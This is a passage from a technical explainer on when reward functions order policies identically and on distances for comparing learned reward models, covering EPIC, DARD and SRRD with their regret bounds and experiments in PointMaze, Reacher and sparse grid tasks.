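Suppose the agent could also walk back from B to A. Shaping would add −5 to that step, so a round trip from A would gain 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. If a developer instead added a bonus of 4.5 for every step from A to B, with no deduction for going back, an agent would earn about 23.7 by walking back and forth forever but only 5.4 by going to the goal.

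When a run ends after a finite number of steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer vanishes, so *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) requires the potential to be zero in the states where a run ends. For example, adding 1 to every reward in an endless run with γ = 0.9 is potential shaping with Φ = −10 everywhere, and it doesn't change the optimal behaviour. If reaching G ends the run, the same addition gives the agent a reason to stay at B and keep collecting the extra reward.

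For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, the response ends the run, so shaping subtracts a number Φ(x) that depends only on the prompt x. For example, raising the scores of all responses to one prompt by 7 and lowering those of all responses to another by 3 leaves the ordering of policies unchanged.

### Scaling and redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant c > 0. This also multiplies every J(π) by c, so the ordering of policies stays the same. With a KL penalty, however, scaling changes the best policy unless developers also multiply β by c.

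A less familiar change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping its expected value. The name comes from S′, the symbol for the random next state. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

𝔼[R₁(s,a,S′)] = 𝔼[R₂(s,a,S′)],

where 𝔼 is the average over next states, weighted by the transition dynamics.

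Suppose the robot's hallway is slippery, so that trying door A leads to room A with probability 0.8 and to room B with probability 0.2. Under the owner's rewards, this step earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 on average. If the rewards for this step are changed to −20 for ending up in A and 89 for ending up in B, the average is still 1.8, and no policy's expected return changes. Transitions that never happen, such as walking through a wall, have a probability of zero, so a reward function can assign them any number without affecting expected returns.

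### The policy-ordering theorem

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions order all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

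Each change preserves the ordering, as we have seen. The converse can be sketched by writing J(π) as a weighted sum of rewards, where each transition is weighted by how often π makes it, with later visits discounted. Two such sums can rank all policies identically only if J₂ equals cJ₁ plus a constant, for some positive c. Every policy then earns the same return under the reward function R₂ − cR₁. Let V(s) be that return for an agent starting in s. Since no action is better than any other, the average reward for each action in s must be V(s) minus γ times the average of V(s′). This is potential shaping with Φ = −V, combined with S′-redistribution if the reward is spread differently over the next states.

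*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a closely related test for an added reward F. In a fixed environment, adding F preserves the ordering of policies for every original reward function exactly when all policies are optimal under F alone.

Having the same optimal policies is a weaker condition. The earlier reward model that wrongly ranked room C above room B still sends the robot to A, as the owner's rewards do. But the two reward functions rank the remaining policies differently, so no combination of the three changes turns one into the other.

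### Equivalence in one environment or in all of them

The theorem holds for a particular set of transition dynamics and a particular discount factor. If the hallway floor becomes less slippery, so that door A leads to room A 90% of the time, the robot's return for trying door A under the owner's rewards rises from 18 to 19. Under the altered rewards of −20 and 89, it falls from 18 to 8. Door B still returns 10, so the best policy under the altered rewards is now to choose door B, and the two reward functions are no longer equivalent.

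With more extreme rewards, a smaller change in the floor would have been enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any change in the dynamics, however small, makes some previously equivalent reward functions about as different as two reward functions can be.

They proved the same for the discount factor, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The shaped rewards in the A, B and G example cancel only for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.87, an agent at B gets a return of about −3.85 by staying there forever and −4 by going to G, so an agent trained on these rewards does better by never reaching the goal.

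These are worst cases, and they depend on which reward functions are allowed. If rewards depend only on the state and action, not the next state, S′-redistribution alone changes nothing. Skalse and Abate note that this restriction helps only if the ground-truth reward also has this form.

Gleave and colleagues use a stricter definition of equivalence, which allows potential shaping and positive scaling but not S′-redistribution. Reward functions that are equivalent in this sense have the same optimal policies for all transition dynamics and starting states, as long as γ stays the same. Ng and colleagues had already proved that shaping is the only addition to a reward function with such a general guarantee. For any other addition, there are some dynamics and some original reward for which no policy is optimal both before and after the addition.

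The stricter definition can be slightly too strict for particular pairs of reward functions. Skalse and Abate describe two functions that reward only one action in one state. The first gives 1 or 0.5 depending on the next state, and the second swaps the two values. Whatever the dynamics, J(π) under either function is a positive number times how often the agent takes that action, so both functions always order policies the same way. Yet shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other.

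The choice of definition affects which differences a distance can measure. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, so it can separate two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions. The STARC distances do depend on the dynamics and give such a pair a distance of zero. Impossible transitions matter only to a developer who expects the environment to change or plans to use the reward function in another one.

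### Partial identifiability

The same equivalences limit what a reward model can learn from data. A reward function is partially identifiable if several reward functions would fit even unlimited data equally well. Skalse and colleagues worked out, for several common kinds of data, which reward functions fit equally well.

Suppose people compare complete runs that start at A in the A, B and G example. Each run has the same return under the original rewards as under the shaped ones, so the two can't be distinguished by any number of comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons might well give −4 for reaching the goal. That would alarm anyone who inspected the model, although it would produce the right behaviour at that discount factor.

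Shorter clips reveal more. Under the original rewards, a clip of the step from B to G has a higher return than a clip of the step from A to B, and under the shaped rewards it has a lower one. Unlimited comparisons of clips of every length would determine every reward except those of impossible transitions, provided that labellers erred exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Labellers who never erred would reveal less, because their choices would show only which clip has the higher return. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often a labeller prefers a clip also shows how much higher its return is, and a preference 73% of the time means a difference of 1. The size of the differences matters in a random environment, because the best policy can depend on whether getting the middle of three outcomes for certain is better than an even chance of the best or the worst, which a ranking of the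 three doesn't settle.

For language models, people usually compare responses to the same prompt. These comparisons don't determine the reward's offset for each prompt. If a reward model's scores average 5 for the responses to one prompt and −3 for the responses to another, the first set is not necessarily better.

Some demonstrations reveal more about the reward function than others. A demonstrator who always takes door A doesn't show whether room B is better than room C, which the robot needs to know if door A is locked. Many algorithms instead assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes, with worse ones less frequent according to a fixed formula. Unlimited demonstrations of this kind determine the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that if the formula is right,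 the learned reward function is guaranteed to order policies correctly in that environment. However, people rarely fit such formulas. For one common version, Skalse and Abate proved that misjudging how noisy the demonstrator is only rescales the learned reward, which preserves the ordering, but that no other error in the formula is guaranteed to preserve it.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data, then treat it as the true one. This is safe if all the candidates are equivalent for the intended use, but checking that is often difficult. They propose choosing the policy, or other output the reward is needed for, that has the smallest loss under the worst candidate. This also gives an upper bound on the loss, so a developer can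 see when the data are too uninformative to rely on. So far they have an algorithm only for estimating how much better one given policy is than another, with a small proof-of-concept experiment.

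## EPIC: a distance that ignores reward shaping

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to compare two reward functions while ignoring potential shaping and positive scaling. EPIC first canonicalises each reward function, replacing it with a standard representative that is the same for all reward functions differing only by shaping. It then computes the Pearson distance between the two representatives, which depends only on their correlation and so ignores differences of scale.

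### Removing the shaping

The canonical version of a reward function R gives the transition from s to s′ by action a the reward

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + 𝔼[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

S, A and S′ are random variables. S and S′ are drawn independently from one distribution over states, and A is drawn from a distribution over actions. The user chooses both distributions. The average of R(s,A,S′) is therefore the average reward for leaving s when the next state is drawn from the user's distribution instead of the environment's dynamics.

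Suppose someone shapes R with a potential Φ, whose average over the state distribution is m. Each term of the formula then changes as follows.

| Term | Change caused by shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s,a,s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| 𝔼[γR(s′,A,S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −𝔼[R(s,A,S′)] | Φ(s) − γm |
| −𝔼[γR(S,A,S′)] | γm − γ²m |

The second term cancels the potential of the state the agent enters, and the third cancels the potential of the state it leaves. The last term removes the leftover constants. The changes that shaping makes to the four terms therefore add up to zero, so R and its shaped version have the same canonical form. In that form, the average reward for leaving any state is zero.

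The A, B and G example shows this in numbers. The original function gives 1 for entering G and 0 otherwise, and the shaped one gives 4.5 for going from A to B and −4 for going from B to G. With γ = 0.9 and equal weight on the three states, the calculation is:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average for leaving A | 0.333 | 1.833 |
| Average for leaving B | 0.333 | −3.167 |
| Average for leaving G | 0 | 1.5 |
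| Average over all transitions | 0.222 | 0.056 |
| Canonical reward, A → B | 0 + 0.3 − 0.333 − 0.2 = −0.233 | 4.5 − 2.85 − 1.833 − 0.05 = −0.233 |
| Canonical reward, B → G | 1 + 0 − 0.333 − 0.2 = 0.467 | −4 + 1.35 + 3.167 − 0.05 = 0.467 |

The averages include transitions that cannot happen, such as a jump straight from A to G, which earns 1 under both functions. Gleave and colleagues include them so that the distance still applies if the environment changes.

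Because of these averages, a mistake in the reward for one transition also shifts the canonical rewards of others. If the mistake has size λ and concerns action u from state x to state x′, the correction that canonicalisation adds to any transition changes by at most

λ(1 + γp(x)) p(u) p(x′),

where p is the probability of each state or action in the chosen distributions. With three equally likely states and one action, this is 0.43λ. With a hundred states it is about 0.01λ. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend distributions that spread their weight widely.

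### The Pearson distance and the coverage distribution

The second step takes a set of transitions and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on them. The Pearson distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98. Multiplying one reward function by a positive number doesn't change the correlation ρ, so the distance ignores scale as well as shaping. In the A, B and G example, the original reward is at distance 0 from its shaped version and distance 1 from its negative. Under the L2 distance, the shaped version was much further from the original than the negative was.

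The transitions come from the *coverage distribution*, which sets each transition's weight in the comparison. The example of the robot choosing between rooms shows how much the distance depends on this distribution. The owner's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the flawed reward model gives 2, 0 and 1. These rewards depend only on the room the robot enters, so canonicalisation only subtracts a constant. If the coverage distribution gives equal weight to entering each room, the correlation is 0.5 and the distance is also 0.5, which reveals the flaw that the rollout method missed. If the distribution contains only transitions into A and B, however, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, because both functions give A a higher reward than B and the sample doesn't include C.

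EPIC can be calculated exactly in small environments. In others, Gleave and colleagues estimate it from two samples, one of transitions from the coverage distribution and one of state-action pairs for the averages. They have to combine every transition with every pair, so 32,768 of each require about a billion evaluations of the reward function. Each evaluation takes little compute with the small networks they used.

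### How far the distance limits regret

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance guarantees low regret. Let R₁ be the ground-truth reward, R₂ the learned one, and D the EPIC distance between them. An agent that follows the best policy for R₂ instead of the best policy for R₁ has a regret of at most

16 K ‖R₁‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

The factor ‖R₁‖₂, the root mean square of the ground-truth rewards over the coverage distribution, is there because regret grows with the scale of the rewards and D does not. K measures how poorly the coverage distribution represents the behavior of the two best policies. It must be large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If a policy goes through a door 20% of the time at some step and only 2% of the transitions in the coverage distribution go through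 it, K must be at least 10.

The proof first rescales both canonical rewards to a root mean square of 1. On transitions from the coverage distribution, they differ by at most 2D on average. A policy can visit the transitions where they differ most up to K times as often as they occur in the coverage distribution, so its average reward per step differs by at most 2KD between the two functions. Summing over discounted steps divides this bound by 1 − γ. Regret compares two policies, which doubles the bound, and undoing the rescaling multiplies it by at most 4‖R₁‖₂.

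Each of these steps assumes the worst case, so the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and ‖R₁‖₂ = 1, the regret is at most 16,000 times the distance. To guarantee a regret below 1, the distance would have to be below about 0.00006, or about 0.0006 if K had its smallest possible value, 1. The best learned reward function in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment was at a distance of 0.026, which with K = 10 would guarantee only a regret below about 420. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a return of 100.

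K is also hard to calculate, because doing so requires the optimal policies for both reward functions, and the purpose of comparing the rewards directly is to avoid training those policies. If the coverage distribution gives every transition equal weight, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and 4 actions.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the theorem also requires the coverage distribution to draw states, actions and next states independently, in the same way as the canonicalisation step. In recordings of a real agent, the next state depends on the current one, so the proof doesn't strictly cover distances computed from such recordings.

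The bound still shows that the regret goes to zero as the distance does, in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor where K stays finite. Gleave and colleagues extended this result to continuous environments, if the rewards change smoothly.

A large distance, however, does not guarantee that there is any regret. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return and the regret is zero for any pair of reward functions. Skalse and colleagues also proved that the upper bound fails under a stricter definition of regret, which measures the loss as a share of the range of returns that policies can achieve.

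### Two simpler distances for comparison

Gleave and colleagues devised two baselines to compare EPIC with.

*Episode return correlation* (ERC) records complete runs, adds up the rewards of each run under both functions, and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of totals. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of an endless run, which doesn't change the distance if every run starts in the same state s₀. If the starting state varies, shaping can move the distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Adding the same huge potential at one of the starting states to both functions makes their returns almost perfectly correlated, so the distance approaches 0, while adding opposite potentials makes it approach 1.

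*Nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC) measures the ordinary numerical distance from the second reward function to the nearest function equivalent to the first. It then divides this by the corresponding distance for a reward of zero everywhere, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. In all but small environments, finding the nearest function requires gradient descent, with a neural network representing the potential, and the search may not find it. NPEC can also give a different result when the two reward functions are swapped, so it is not a pseudometric.

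The first tests used hand-written reward functions, for which the right answer was known. In the PointMass task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the middle. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the middle and 0 elsewhere. The dense reward adds shaping based on the distance from the middle. Each had two versions, with and without a penalty for strong acceleration. A fifth reward function was the negative distance from the middle. The coverage distribution came from an agent acting at random.

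The EPIC distance between the sparse and dense rewards was less than 0.001, both with the penalty and without it. For one of these equivalent pairs, ERC gave a distance of 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58. ERC failed because the runs started at random positions, and NPEC failed because its search had not found the nearest function.

The time needed for all 25 comparisons among the five functions varied widely. The last column gives the width of the widest 95% confidence interval.

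| Method | Time | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples of each kind | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples of each kind | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |

The figures for EPIC with the larger samples come from 30 repetitions, and those for NPEC from only three. The paper's main text gives NPEC's running time as 31 hours, but its appendix gives 8. Both are longer than training policies took, which was about four hours.

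A task on a 3 × 3 grid produced an example of the false positive that affects rollouts. Two of the reward functions lead to the same route when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them takes a different row and accepts a reward of −1 to avoid the risk of falling into a "cliff" with a reward of −4. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27.

ERC reflected one similarity between rewards that EPIC missed. Gleave and colleagues compared rewards for running with rewards for doing backflips in a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC gave every such pair a distance of about 0.71, as if the two rewards were unrelated, while ERC gave a lower distance when both rewarded movement in the same direction. Gleave and colleagues suggest that ERC may be useful because it is simple, but not by itself.

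### Learned reward functions in a maze

Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze to test whether the distance predicts how well policies perform. In this task, an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models on artificial data generated from the known ground-truth reward. One learned by regression on the correct reward for each transition, and another learned from comparisons between short clips. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward model and a policy together from an expert's demonstrations. One AIRL model could base its reward only on the state, while the other could also use the action.

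They measured each model's EPIC distance from the ground truth with three coverage distributions, taken from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two with a probability of 5% at each step. They then trained new policies on each reward model, first in the original maze and then in one with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze runs straight into it. They measured the returns with the ground-truth reward and averaged them over nine training runs. Returns closer to zero are better.

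| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

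The two models close to the ground truth produced good policies in both mazes, and the two distant ones produced bad policies in both. Although the distances were computed using only the original maze, they also correctly predicted the results in the other one.

The choice of coverage distribution made little difference to EPIC here. The order of the four models stayed the same, and no model's distance changed by as much as a factor of two. The baselines were less stable. With random coverage, NPEC placed the state-only AIRL model 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison model, but only twice as far with expert coverage. For ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

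The AIRL models also show why the choice of rollout matters. The policies trained alongside them earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as a policy trained on the ground-truth reward, so a developer who looked only at those policies would have approved both reward models. Policies trained from scratch on the same models earned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues infer that the learned rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies made but wrong on the different ones a new policy tries.

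Four reward models, two good and two bad, are too few to show how precisely the distance predicts returns. In the changed maze, the comparison model led to a better policy than the regression model, although it was further from the ground truth. It even led to a better policy than the ground truth did, which suggests the small differences between the best policies come from policy training and not from the rewards. Gleave and colleagues also measured the reward models at many points during their training and found that distance and regret rose and fell together. Skalse and colleagues later tested EPIC on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments, where its correlation with regret was 0.778.

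### A reward function built to fool the metric

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward function, Mirage, to make all of these distances fail. It is identical to the ground-truth reward except near one "mirage" state, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. That state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall, and not on the way to the goal. A policy that optimises Mirage has a strong incentive to go there. The policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the changed one, about as little as the worst of the learned models.

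With random coverage, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the ground truth was 0.017, half that of the regression model, so a developer choosing by EPIC would have picked Mirage over all four learned models. With expert coverage, the distance was 0.00005. A random agent rarely reaches the mirage state, and an expert who heads straight for the goal almost never does, so the samples contained hardly any transitions on which the two functions differ. ERC and NPEC also gave small distances under both distributions.

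With the mixture, the distance rose to 0.397, nearly the same as for the state-only AIRL model. The expert's moves often carry the agent around the wall, and the random ones then lead it away from the goal and into the area with the mirage.

This is consistent with the regret bound. The best policy for Mirage spends its time in a place that the random and expert samples hardly cover, so K is enormous and the bound allows a large regret despite the small distance. But a developer who doesn't know about the mirage can't know that K is enormous.

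The one faint warning sign was a wide confidence interval with random coverage. A few rare transitions determined the result, so the 95% interval for the distance ran from 0.003 to 0.035, whereas the regression model's was only 0.0006 wide. With expert coverage, the whole interval lay below 0.0001.

Sampling more widely does not always help. In one test, Gleave and colleagues filled in states and next states with random numbers, which covers a lot of space but produces mostly physically impossible jumps. Mirage again looked almost identical to the ground truth, with a distance of 0.00006. In another test, they confined a random agent to a small square away from the goal. Mirage looked just as good, but the distance for the regression model, the best of the four, rose to 0.71, as if the model were unrelated to the ground truth.

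Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of *plausible* transitions. They also conclude that any black-box method for evaluating a reward model, including rollouts, can be trusted only on the transitions that occur during the test. Their slides add that narrow coverage tends to make reward functions look too similar, while broad coverage makes them look too different. The mixture worked for Mirage because an expert policy was available and happened to pass near the flaw. When a reward model's flaw is unknown, nobody can say in advance which mixture would reach it.

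### How researchers have used EPIC since

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances such as EPIC for datasets that include ground-truth rewards, and researchers have mostly used EPIC on such benchmarks. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for learning robot rewards from video. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, its rewards had EPIC distances of 0.47 to 0.54 from the hand-written rewards, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for three other methods. The new method is clearly better by this measure, but a distance of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.56.

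*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports less favourable results for EPIC as a predictor. It studies systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code, trains policies on them and revises the code based on the results. The researchers computed the EPIC distance between the best reward function from each round and the benchmark's own. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distances were about 0.2 for three of the systems and 0.3 for a fourth, well below the 0.65 for random reward functions. On four movement tasks, they were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random ones.

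Yet within a task, the distance had almost no relationship to how well the policies performed. Its Spearman correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on the first set of tasks and +0.08 on the second. Revising the code rarely brought the rewards closer to the supplied ones. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose significantly in ten.

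Several features of the study could explain this. The sampled transitions came only from competent policies, which is the kind of narrow coverage that hid Mirage. The distances also covered a much smaller range than the 0.03 to 0.9 in PointMaze, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Finally, the benchmark scores a robot arm by how often it completes the task, not by its return under the supplied reward function. A reward function can be far from the supplied one and still teach the arm to open a drawer.

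## Distances that avoid impossible or unseen transitions

EPIC removes shaping by averaging rewards over pairs of states drawn independently, so many of the transitions in its averages could never happen. A hand-written reward function usually gives sensible values for these transitions because its formula applies everywhere. A reward model, however, is trained only on transitions from some environment. It still returns a number for inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution inputs), such as a household robot teleporting across a room, but its training gives no reason to expect that number to be right.

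In the A, B and G example, only four of the nine pairs of states are possible transitions: A → B, B → B, B → G and G → G. Suppose a network has learned the rewards for these four perfectly but gives a reward that is 10 points too high for a jump from A to G. No policy can make that jump, so for training, the network is as good as the ground-truth reward. Yet the error lowers EPIC's canonical reward for A → B by 3.3 relative to the other three. With equal weight on the four possible transitions, the EPIC distance from the ground truth is 0.49 instead of 0.

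### DARD: averaging over reachable states

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to solve this problem. It needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. This can be a simulator or a network trained on recorded transitions. DARD's canonical reward is

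R(s,a,s′) + 𝔼[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)].

A is a random action, S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is a state it could reach from s′. The transition model supplies both states, whereas EPIC draws states regardless of whether the agent could reach them. As in EPIC, the distance is the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards.

Shaping still cancels. The second and third terms remove the potentials of s′ and s but add the average potentials of S″ and S′, which the last term removes. This works even if the transition model is wrong, because the same S′ and S″ appear throughout.

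The last term is also the weak point, because S″ is a successor of s′, not of S′. Suppose a robot moves at most one metre per step along a corridor, and the transition takes it from 10 metres to 11. S′ can be as low as 9 and S″ as high as 12, so the last term can include an impossible three-metre jump. This jump is still much closer to the training data than the jumps along the whole corridor in EPIC's averages.

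In the A, B and G example, DARD uses one impossible transition, G → B, while EPIC uses five. The network's error on the jump from A to G no longer affects the distance, which is 0 under DARD. But if the network scored G → B 10 points too low, the DARD distance would be 0.996, nearly the maximum, even though no policy's return would change. The 0.996 figure assumes that staying and going are equally likely in the averages.

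### Experiments with learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal while avoiding balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. Both have continuous states and two-dimensional actions.

The researchers trained two of the reward models by regression on a shaped version of the ground-truth reward, one with ordinary transitions and the other with the kind of randomly combined transitions that EPIC uses. They trained a third on comparisons between clips. They also wrote a reward function that equals the shaped reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. They trained policies on each reward function and measured the returns with the ground-truth reward. The distances below use transitions from a random policy, and all figures are averages over five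 runs.

| Reward function | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped ground truth | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, random combinations | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
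| Regression, ordinary transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression models are good evidence that out-of-distribution inputs distort EPIC distances. They produced equally good policies in Bouncing Balls, but the EPIC distance was 0.014 for the model trained on the kind of transitions EPIC uses and 0.690 for the other. The effect may be smaller in other tasks, since the researchers deliberately gave the Bouncing Balls networks input features that are unreliable on impossible transitions.

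The evidence that DARD predicts policy quality is weaker. Only the last two rows show reward models that a developer could realistically train, and in Bouncing Balls EPIC ordered them correctly, as DARD did. In Reacher, EPIC gave the comparison model the smaller distance even though that model led to a much worse policy. DARD ordered the two correctly with both random and expert coverage, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 were a poor guide to the size of the gap between the policies, which earned 82.3 and 32.8.

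Another test in Reacher used 128 reward functions that combined the same three components with random weights. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns. But both the distances and the returns depended heavily on whether the reward for reaching the target was positive or negative, a large and easily detected difference. The reward functions were also formulas rather than networks, so the test did not involve out-of-distribution errors.

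Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model changed most of the distances very little. The exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the distance for the regression model fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned transition model overestimated how far the arm would move, so it often predicted states clearly outside the target zone, where rewards are easier to predict. Errors like this can hide differences between reward functions. For example, Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving transition model that never predicts a collision because collisions are rare in its data. DARD could then treat two reward functions that differ only on collisions as equivalent, unless the coverage distribution contains collisions.

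DARD did badly in PointMaze, the maze task from the EPIC experiments. A reward model trained by regression had EPIC distances of 0.015 with random coverage and 0.034 with expert coverage, but DARD distances of 0.195 and 0.480. Each step in PointMaze is so short that all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward. DARD subtracts these similar rewards from one another, which leaves mostly the network's noise. When the researchers made each step five times longer, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. EPIC also works well in this maze because the ground-truth reward does not depend on the next state. Networks trained on that reward tend to ignore the next state, so impossible next states have little effect on the EPIC distance. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes DARD as more predictive and accurate than EPIC, which is true for Reacher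 but not for PointMaze.

### Objections to DARD's canonical form

Skalse and colleagues object to the way DARD removes shaping. EPIC's canonical reward is a shaped version of the original, so it orders policies the same way. DARD's last term depends on s and s′ jointly, so it can't be written as potential shaping, and the canonical reward may order policies differently from the original. No one has shown that two reward functions with the same DARD canonical form always differ only by shaping. Canonicalising a second time can also change the result.

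DARD also has no proven regret bound. Skalse and colleagues point out that there could therefore be pairs of reward functions with a small DARD distance and unlimited regret. Nobody has shown that such pairs exist, but a developer can't rule them out.

They did prove the opposite failure, a positive distance between equivalent reward functions. Their environment has three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does. Both reward functions give 0 for every possible transition. For impossible transitions, the first gives 1 for one action and the second gives 1 for the other. All policies earn 0 under both, yet the DARD distance is positive. This proof needs a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions, because with only possible ones, both canonical rewards would be zero everywhere and their correlation would be undefined. However, the error on G → B above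 shows that the fault can also occur when the coverage distribution contains only possible transitions.

In tests on small random environments with 32 states, DARD had a correlation of 0.782 with regret, barely higher than EPIC's 0.778. The reward functions in these tests were defined for every transition, so the comparison did not include the problem DARD was meant to solve.

### When most rewards are missing

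A different problem arises when the evaluator has only a list of recorded transitions with their rewards and can't look up the reward for any other transition. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that the missing rewards leave some of the shaping in place.

Suppose shaping has subtracted a potential of 20 from the reward for each transition out of state s. EPIC's average over those transitions should add the 20 back. If the list contains only a quarter of them, the usual sample formula sums their rewards but still divides by the full number, so it restores only 5 of the 20. The remaining 15 distorts the canonical reward. In a simulation with eight states and random potentials of up to 20, the correct canonical reward was always 0. The standard deviation of EPIC's estimate was 0 with a complete list, 2.84 with a third of the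 transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. DARD uses fewer transitions and was more stable, but its last term needs transitions that the list often lacks.

Dividing by the number of recorded transitions helps. It removes the potential of s completely, but leaves the average potential of the states recorded after s, which varies from one s to another. The new metric, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds terms to cancel these averages too. Its canonical reward is

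R(s,a,s′) + 𝔼[γR(s′,A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ those that follow s, except states where a run ends. S₃ contains the starting states of all recorded transitions, and S₄ their next states. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively.

The first four terms remove the potentials of s and s′ but leave the average potentials of S₁ to S₄. Each of the other four terms removes one of these averages and introduces the average potential of S₅ or S₆. The averages for S₅ and S₆ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only the last two terms pair states that need not follow one another. The list will contain at least some of the transitions used in these two terms, because S₃ includes S₂ and S₄ includes S₁.

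Nyanhongo and colleagues proved upper limits on the leftover shaping relative to the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. This is weaker support for SRRD than it looks, because the worst-case leftover shaping in the proof is 2M for all three methods. The limits differ because each is 2M divided by Z times the number of terms that remain, which is six for SRRD, three for DARD and two for EPIC. The researchers caution that the order may not hold in practice.

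Unlike DARD, SRRD has a regret bound, which is twice as large as EPIC's for the same distance. It assumes that the starting states and next states have the same distribution. That isn't quite true of a task that ends at a goal, because the goal occurs only as a next state.

### Experiments with sparse data

The controlled tests used 20 × 20 grids. The researchers sampled transitions from a reward function and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was always zero. They varied the number of recorded runs from 1 to 2,000 and averaged results over 200 simulations. When the agent sometimes jumped to a random state, SRRD approached zero with the fewest transitions, generally followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, at most 1,600 of the 640,000 combinations of state, action and next state were possible in the plain grid. SRRD was clearly the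 best there, while EPIC did about as badly as a Pearson distance with no canonicalisation.

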